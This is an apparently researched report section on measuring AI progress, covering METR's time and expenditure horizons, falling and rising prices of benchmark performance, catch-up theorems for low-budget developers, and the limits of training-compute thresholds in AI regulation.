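The slope b describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks that take people one hour and 20% of tasks that take them 16 hours. These results fit a slope of 1 and a horizon of four hours, but its 80% horizon is only one hour.

The time horizon uses human time only to measure a task's difficulty, so it does not compare models with people at equal time or cost. A model with a four-hour horizon does not necessarily work for four hours or cost as much as four hours of human labour. Kwa and colleagues gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off, and lower token caps can shorten the measured horizon.

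The measured horizon also depends on who the human testers are and how many tasks they complete. METR's testers were experienced professionals. Less experienced testers would take longer, which would lengthen the measured horizons. As of its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimated horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that most tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than ordinary jobs. Agents did worse on messier tasks.

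#### METR's findings in November 2026

In its original data, METR found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

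People still did better than models on some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is a poor guide to how well models will do on hard-to-score ones.

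### Expenditure horizons

METR's expenditure horizon, introduced in July 2026, compares people and agents at equal cost. It is the largest budget at which an agent still achieves at least as much as people would with the same money. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human score, then:

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Unlike the time horizon, this measure uses the whole score curve and counts human wages, model fees and experiment costs in one unit. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, where entrants shorten the training time of a small language model.

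#### The price of a 1% speedup

METR first estimated the cost of a 1% speedup when people do the work. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or 14 to 15 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the model's estimates to match the contributors' accounts. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

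The true cost could be much higher. One contributor reported about 500 more hours of thinking and discussion over the year, and some records used ideas from papers that had taken other researchers months. METR left out what the contributors spent on chips, but this was only about $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

#### What the agents achieved

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record. They could use 32 H100 chips and worked for up to five days. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, and METR considers its setup wasteful. But the models' progress slowed so sharply that cheaper experiments would probably not have changed the horizons much.

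GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The next table shows the two best models under three assumptions about how much people need to spend to get a 1% speedup.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
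| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. The order of the two models reverses at the lowest assumed cost, though they are only $40 apart. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 budget for a run, so using it means assuming that the agent would have found nothing more with extra money. The horizons are useful for comparing models on this problem, but too uncertain to decide whether to hire a person or run an agent.

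Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, as much as one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked a GPT-5.5 change that loaded the training data faster, but rejected changes that fitted the exact loss target too closely. The agents' contribution was small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human labour over the contest's history.

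Prior knowledge also complicated this comparison. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 set out to apply "known speedrun improvements" and named techniques from later records, evidently from memory. METR discarded those runs, started again from the newer record, and found no sign that any model knew what came after it.

These results are already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, all released before the article appeared. METR compared agents working alone with people working alone, and a person with an agent may do better than either. However, METR cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as evidence that AI help can make people's results worse.

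### When the agent leads at every budget

The expenditure horizon exists only if people's scores eventually overtake the agent's as the budget grows. The table below gives invented scores for people and three agents at different budgets. Each score is the speedup achieved at that budget.

| Budget | People | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
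| $2,500 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| $5,000 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 16.0% | 32.0% |

Agent A starts ahead of people, but its curve then flattens. If the curves are straight between the listed budgets, A's curve crosses the human curve at about $3,400, which is A's expenditure horizon. B and C lead people at every budget, so neither has a finite horizon, and the measure cannot distinguish them even though C achieves twice as much as B for the same money. Even a finite horizon is unstable when the agent's curve and the human curve rise at nearly the same rate, because a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

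METR's measure of cost saving has a similar problem. It is the extra amount people would have to spend to match the agent's result, taken at the budget where that amount is largest. Agent A's first $1,000 buys a 1% speedup that would cost $2,500 in human labour, a saving of $1,500. At the other budgets in the table, A saves less or loses money. Agent B saves $3,000 at a budget of $1,000 and $30,000 at $10,000, and its saving keeps growing with the budget, so there is no largest value.

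In a review of such measures, METR finds that relative cost at a fixed score still works:

relative cost = human cost of reaching the score / agent's cost of reaching it

Reaching a 4% speedup costs $10,000 with people, $2,500 with B and $1,250 with C, so B costs a quarter as much as people and C an eighth as much. In this example, these ratios are the same at every score because the curves for B and C have the same shape as the human curve. Agent A costs 40% as much as people at a 1% speedup but a third more than people at 1.5%, and it never reaches 2%.

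A related measure, which METR calls the continuous time horizon, fixes the agent's budget and estimates how much time or money people would need to reach the same score. With $2,500, B reaches a score that people would need $10,000 to match, and C reaches one that they would need $20,000 to match. Both measures need a human curve that extends to the agent's score. Once agents achieve results that no person has achieved, however much was spent, testers can only estimate the human cost by extrapolating the curve.

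## When the most efficient system is not the most capable

Comparing the compute, data or time that systems need to reach a fixed score leaves out every system that cannot reach it. The system that needs the fewest resources to reach a low score may be unable to reach a higher one, and the highest-scoring system may use more resources than easier work requires. A new model can also beat an older one that took more compute to train.

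### Low ceilings, costly records and cheaper successors

Some systems reach a modest score cheaply but cannot reach a high one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running GPQA Diamond on models available by November 2025. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up most of the cheap and middle parts of the cost-performance frontier. Among these, dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were the cheapest for low scores but levelled off at about 60%. They could therefore suit a buyer who needs 50% but not one who needs 80%. The dense design may not be the cause of this limit, because the mixture-of-experts models that scored higher were often newer and may have had better data and training.

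Some inefficient systems reach scores that no other system does. GPT-4.5 had the highest score in Mertens and colleagues' sample, although they estimated that a typical OpenAI model would have needed only a quarter of the compute to reach the same score. The version of o3 that cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI task was a very expensive way to solve visual puzzles, but it showed that a machine could solve most of them.

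A newer model can also be both more capable and cheaper to train than its predecessor, as GPT-5 probably was.

### How GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training.

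Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it worth using much more compute in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. By its rough figures, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on reasoning training. This reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million, and the developer could spend some of the savings on more post-training to outperform the older model.

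Earlier models show how much reasoning training can raise benchmark scores. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o by adding reasoning training that took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH Level 5, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI believes that using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME problems over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. But part of the improvement comes from the extra inference compute that reasoning models use.

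OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. But in reinforcement learning a model must generate many attempts, which takes more compute with a larger model, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more training problems. It was also short of time, because Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI seems to have chosen the smaller model partly because it could finish it sooner. A model as large as GPT-4.5 with equally good post-training might have been better than either, so the comparison is poor evidence that pretraining compute has stopped mattering.

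The saving is also hard to repeat. Tripling post-training compute raises the total by only 2% when post-training takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, but doubles the total when the two are equal. At the 2025 growth rate of about tenfold every four months, post-training compute would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

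Like GPT-5, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Buyers see efficiency gains mainly as lower prices. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. He tracked how the lowest cost of reaching a given score changed as new models came out, using five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), the main benchmark is GPQA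 Diamond, and the others include chess puzzles.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example. An o3 model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The price fell more than 80-fold a year, well above the average rate.

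The example is extreme partly because it starts with a recent achievement. Prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The rate also varied by subject, from 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics to 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

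Other researchers have measured the price of performance in different ways. An earlier study by Epoch AI used token prices, Gundlach and colleagues used the cost of running whole benchmarks, and MIRI used the cost of running Artificial Analysis' general index. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models.

| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
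|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier study | Tokens from models that reach a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| MIRI | Running the general index at a given score | 73-fold (median) |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running GPQA Diamond or AIME at a given score | 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for model quality | 2-fold |
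| Zhu | A completed task | None |

Token prices have fallen faster than the cost of answering a question because newer models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens per question. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's earlier ones. Their estimates also depend on the score chosen, with cost falling 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. MIRI's figure depends just as much on the starting model. A weighted average of its results gives 32,000-fold a year, mostly because one capability level starts with o1, which was very expensive to run. Without that level, the average is 27-fold.

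Zhu's index falls much more slowly. One likely reason is that it covers prices across the market, while Roodman follows only the cheapest option at any time, and many customers don't switch to a new model as soon as it appears. Zhu also found that the number of tokens per completed task rose faster than token prices fell, so buyers stopped saving on each task. However, the index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded those that models may have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the annual price trend moved by 0.49 log points, which is large given that the whole fall was only 0.73.

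The evidence supports a rapid fall in the lowest price of achieving a given score, probably by about tenfold a year. A typical company's AI bill may not fall that fast, and neither may the underlying computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the technical part of the decline using only open-weight models, whose sellers face more competition and have less room for profit margins. For these models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better methods. Prices can also diverge from costs for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rental prices moved in opposite directions in 2026.

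### The rising price of the best score

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls over time, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen because a small improvement at the frontier can take far more inference compute. If the price of compute falls tenfold but the next percentage point takes 100 times as much compute, setting a new record costs ten times as much as before.

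Suppose the best score today costs $1 per task, and each year the price of a fixed score falls tenfold while the price of the best score rises fivefold. In a year, someone satisfied with today's performance will pay $0.10 per task, while someone who always wants the best model will pay $5.

Some of the progress in scores therefore comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of models on the price-performance frontier rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant. Holding cost constant made less difference on the other two benchmarks, lowering the annual rise from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scores on these two benefited more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly raise inference costs.

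These results are less certain for the record-setting models. Only seven models in the sample set records on GPQA Diamond, and holding cost constant did not change their rate of improvement. With so few models, and with cost and score both rising over time, a regression can hardly separate the effect of cost from improvement over time.

### Whether cheap systems catch up

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether developers with small budgets will eventually match those with large ones. They compare two developers. One spends a constant amount on training, so its effective compute grows only as chips and methods improve. The other benefits from the same improvements and also raises its spending exponentially.

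On any score with a ceiling, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks toward zero. More compute never lowers a developer's score, and the score cannot pass the ceiling, so it must approach some limit. Both developers' effective compute grows without end, so both approach the same limit, and the richer one gets close to it sooner.

On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also assumes that growth eventually becomes regular.) Suppose one developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the other's 100-fold. After t years, the base-10 logarithms of their compute are t and 2t, so on a measure that rises with log compute, the gap is t and widens every year. On a measure that rises with the logarithm of log compute, their scores are log t and log t + log 2, so the gap stays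 at log 2, or about 0.3.

#### The two engineers

The same improvement can look bounded or unbounded depending on what a user wants. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code after every few hours of work and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. That success rate cannot exceed 100%, so cheap and expensive models will eventually be almost equally useful to this engineer. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate. Task length has no ceiling, so this engineer keeps benefiting from the more expensive model.

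The next table illustrates this with the formula that produced the S-shaped curve of accuracy against log compute, using the same exponent (0.154) and initial loss (0.05 per token). At every stage, the cheap developer's effective compute grows 100-fold and the expensive developer's grows 10,000-fold. The last two columns give the longest answer each model gets right half the time.

| Stage | Cheap model, 100-token answers | Expensive model, 100-token answers | Cheap model, longest answer | Expensive model, longest answer |
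|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 29.8% | 28 tokens | 57 tokens |
| 2 | 29.8% | 74.6% | 57 | 240 |
| 3 | 55.1% | 93.1% | 120 | 980 |
| 4 | 74.6% | 98.3% | 240 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 93.1% | 99.9% | 980 | 69,000 |

For the same two models, the expensive model's lead on 100-token answers grows from 21 points to 45 and then shrinks to 7, while its lead on the longest answer grows from twofold to 70-fold.

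Chess is a real example. A program on an inexpensive smartphone can now beat any world champion, so more compute makes almost no difference to a program's chance of beating a person. Compute still matters in games between programs, because a stronger program can beat a weaker one.

#### How far the theorems apply

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures converge even if compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, though convergence then takes longer. Exponential growth fits the record so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Spending cannot grow at that rate forever unless revenue keeps up, and a slowdown would help the followers.

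They also assume that all developers share improvements in chips and methods. Companies keep some methods secret, which slows the followers. On a bounded score, the gap still closes eventually as long as some progress spreads, even if better methods help larger models more, as the Transformer did.

A more serious limitation is that both developers must be on the same curve. If the more efficient system has a lower ceiling, as the dense open models appeared to have on GPQA Diamond, more compute will not close the gap, and its developer will need a better design or better data. Kim and colleagues' data-limited recipes, for example, level off at different losses even with unlimited compute.

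The theorems also don't establish when the gap will narrow. In the table, the gap on a bounded score more than doubles before it starts to close, and the low-budget developer needs a trillion times its initial compute to reach 93%. A regulator or a company might care only about the years when the gap is wide. Finally, some rewards depend only on rank. If a contract goes to the best model, a lead of a tenth of a point can be worth as much as a lead of 20 points.

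### Training compute as a legal proxy for capability

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP relies on a link between training compute and capability, but GPT-5 is a clear exception. The FLOP count also leaves out the compute used to train teacher models.

Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter jointly argued against regulatory thresholds based on total training compute. Such rules cover Google DeepMind's own models. When the EU drafted its AI law, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced better models. A FLOP of reasoning training can now add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, but both count equally toward the total. After training, tools such as web search or a coding program like Anthropic's Claude Code can also make a model much more capable without adding any training compute.

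The law's threshold only needs to identify models that deserve scrutiny, not rank GPT-5 against GPT-4.5, and both could be above it. A highly capable model below the threshold is the greater danger. If a developer used Epoch AI's tenfold reduction in training compute to match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would need only about 5 × 10²⁴. Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.8 each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Legislators could lower the threshold on a schedule to account for steady progress, but according to Epoch AI this is probably not enough when the training process itself keeps changing.

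#### The defence from diminishing returns

The main defence of training-compute thresholds is that users cannot make up for a lack of training compute indefinitely by using more compute for inference. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's study of inference scaling, by a fellow, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, supports the defence with public results from four benchmarks on which scores eventually levelled off.

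He also compared two open OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every effort setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. If this pattern holds generally, extra inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute when tasks are hardest, and those tasks are often the ones that concern regulators. But the comparison covers only two models at two effort settings.

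Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 25 times the tokens is also uncertain. His token counts for a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14. At that rate, replacing training compute with inference takes fewer extra tokens than he suggests.

The four benchmarks also favour the defence, because they test answers to questions rather than long tasks that require tools. McFadyen and colleagues found that every model was still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench. Ruiloba Portilla also did not study repeated attempts with a check on the results. His data therefore support diminishing returns on exam-style questions, but they do not establish an upper limit for agents.

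A second problem remains even if inference has a limit. A developer could use a lot of inference compute to produce excellent training data, train a better model of the same size on it, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla cannot tell whether companies do this, but finds that the conditions for it exist. Running models is getting cheaper, and their size relative to the Chinchilla rule is shrinking by about 42% a year.

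#### What a threshold can still do

Training compute has practical advantages over benchmark scores. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and every company can measure it in the same unit. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first in models trained with very large amounts of compute. A compute threshold is therefore still a reasonable way to choose which models to test, as long as regulators use the tests to judge what those models can do. It is less useful as evidence that a model below it is safe.

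A compute threshold is also weak protection against the spread of a capability. Some harms depend mainly on whether a model can do a particular thing, such as guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues point out that developers with constant budgets may eventually build a model that can do it, so limits on compute would delay the capability's spread rather than prevent it. Other harms depend on an open-ended quantity, such as how many targets an attacker can hit, or on a contest, such as how quickly defenders respond. A lead in compute could still matter for these harms.

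### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Most useful measure | Measure likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What is the greatest risk from current models? | Highest score with tools and the largest budget a dangerous user could afford | Score per dollar |
| How soon will a capability spread? | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, tracked over time | Best score at any price |
| Which learning method is better? | Training compute and data needed for the same score, at several scales | Market price |

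Efficiency does not matter when testing for the greatest risk a system could pose, because a government could spend far more than testers usually do, as Brown pointed out. o3's expensive ARC-AGI run is therefore a better model for such a test than a leaderboard that ranks systems by value for money.

How widely a capability spreads depends on the cost of running a model, which determines who can use the capability, and the cost of training one, which determines who can build it without permission. Roodman's estimate covers only the running cost. Open weights can make the training cost almost irrelevant, because anyone can run a model once its developer has released it.

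To judge a learning method, researchers need to retrain systems under controlled conditions and report any teacher models used and the number of experiments they ran. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 differ in size, data, post-training and inference compute, so comparing them cannot isolate the value of any one method. A company choosing between the two could ignore these differences and test both on its own tasks.
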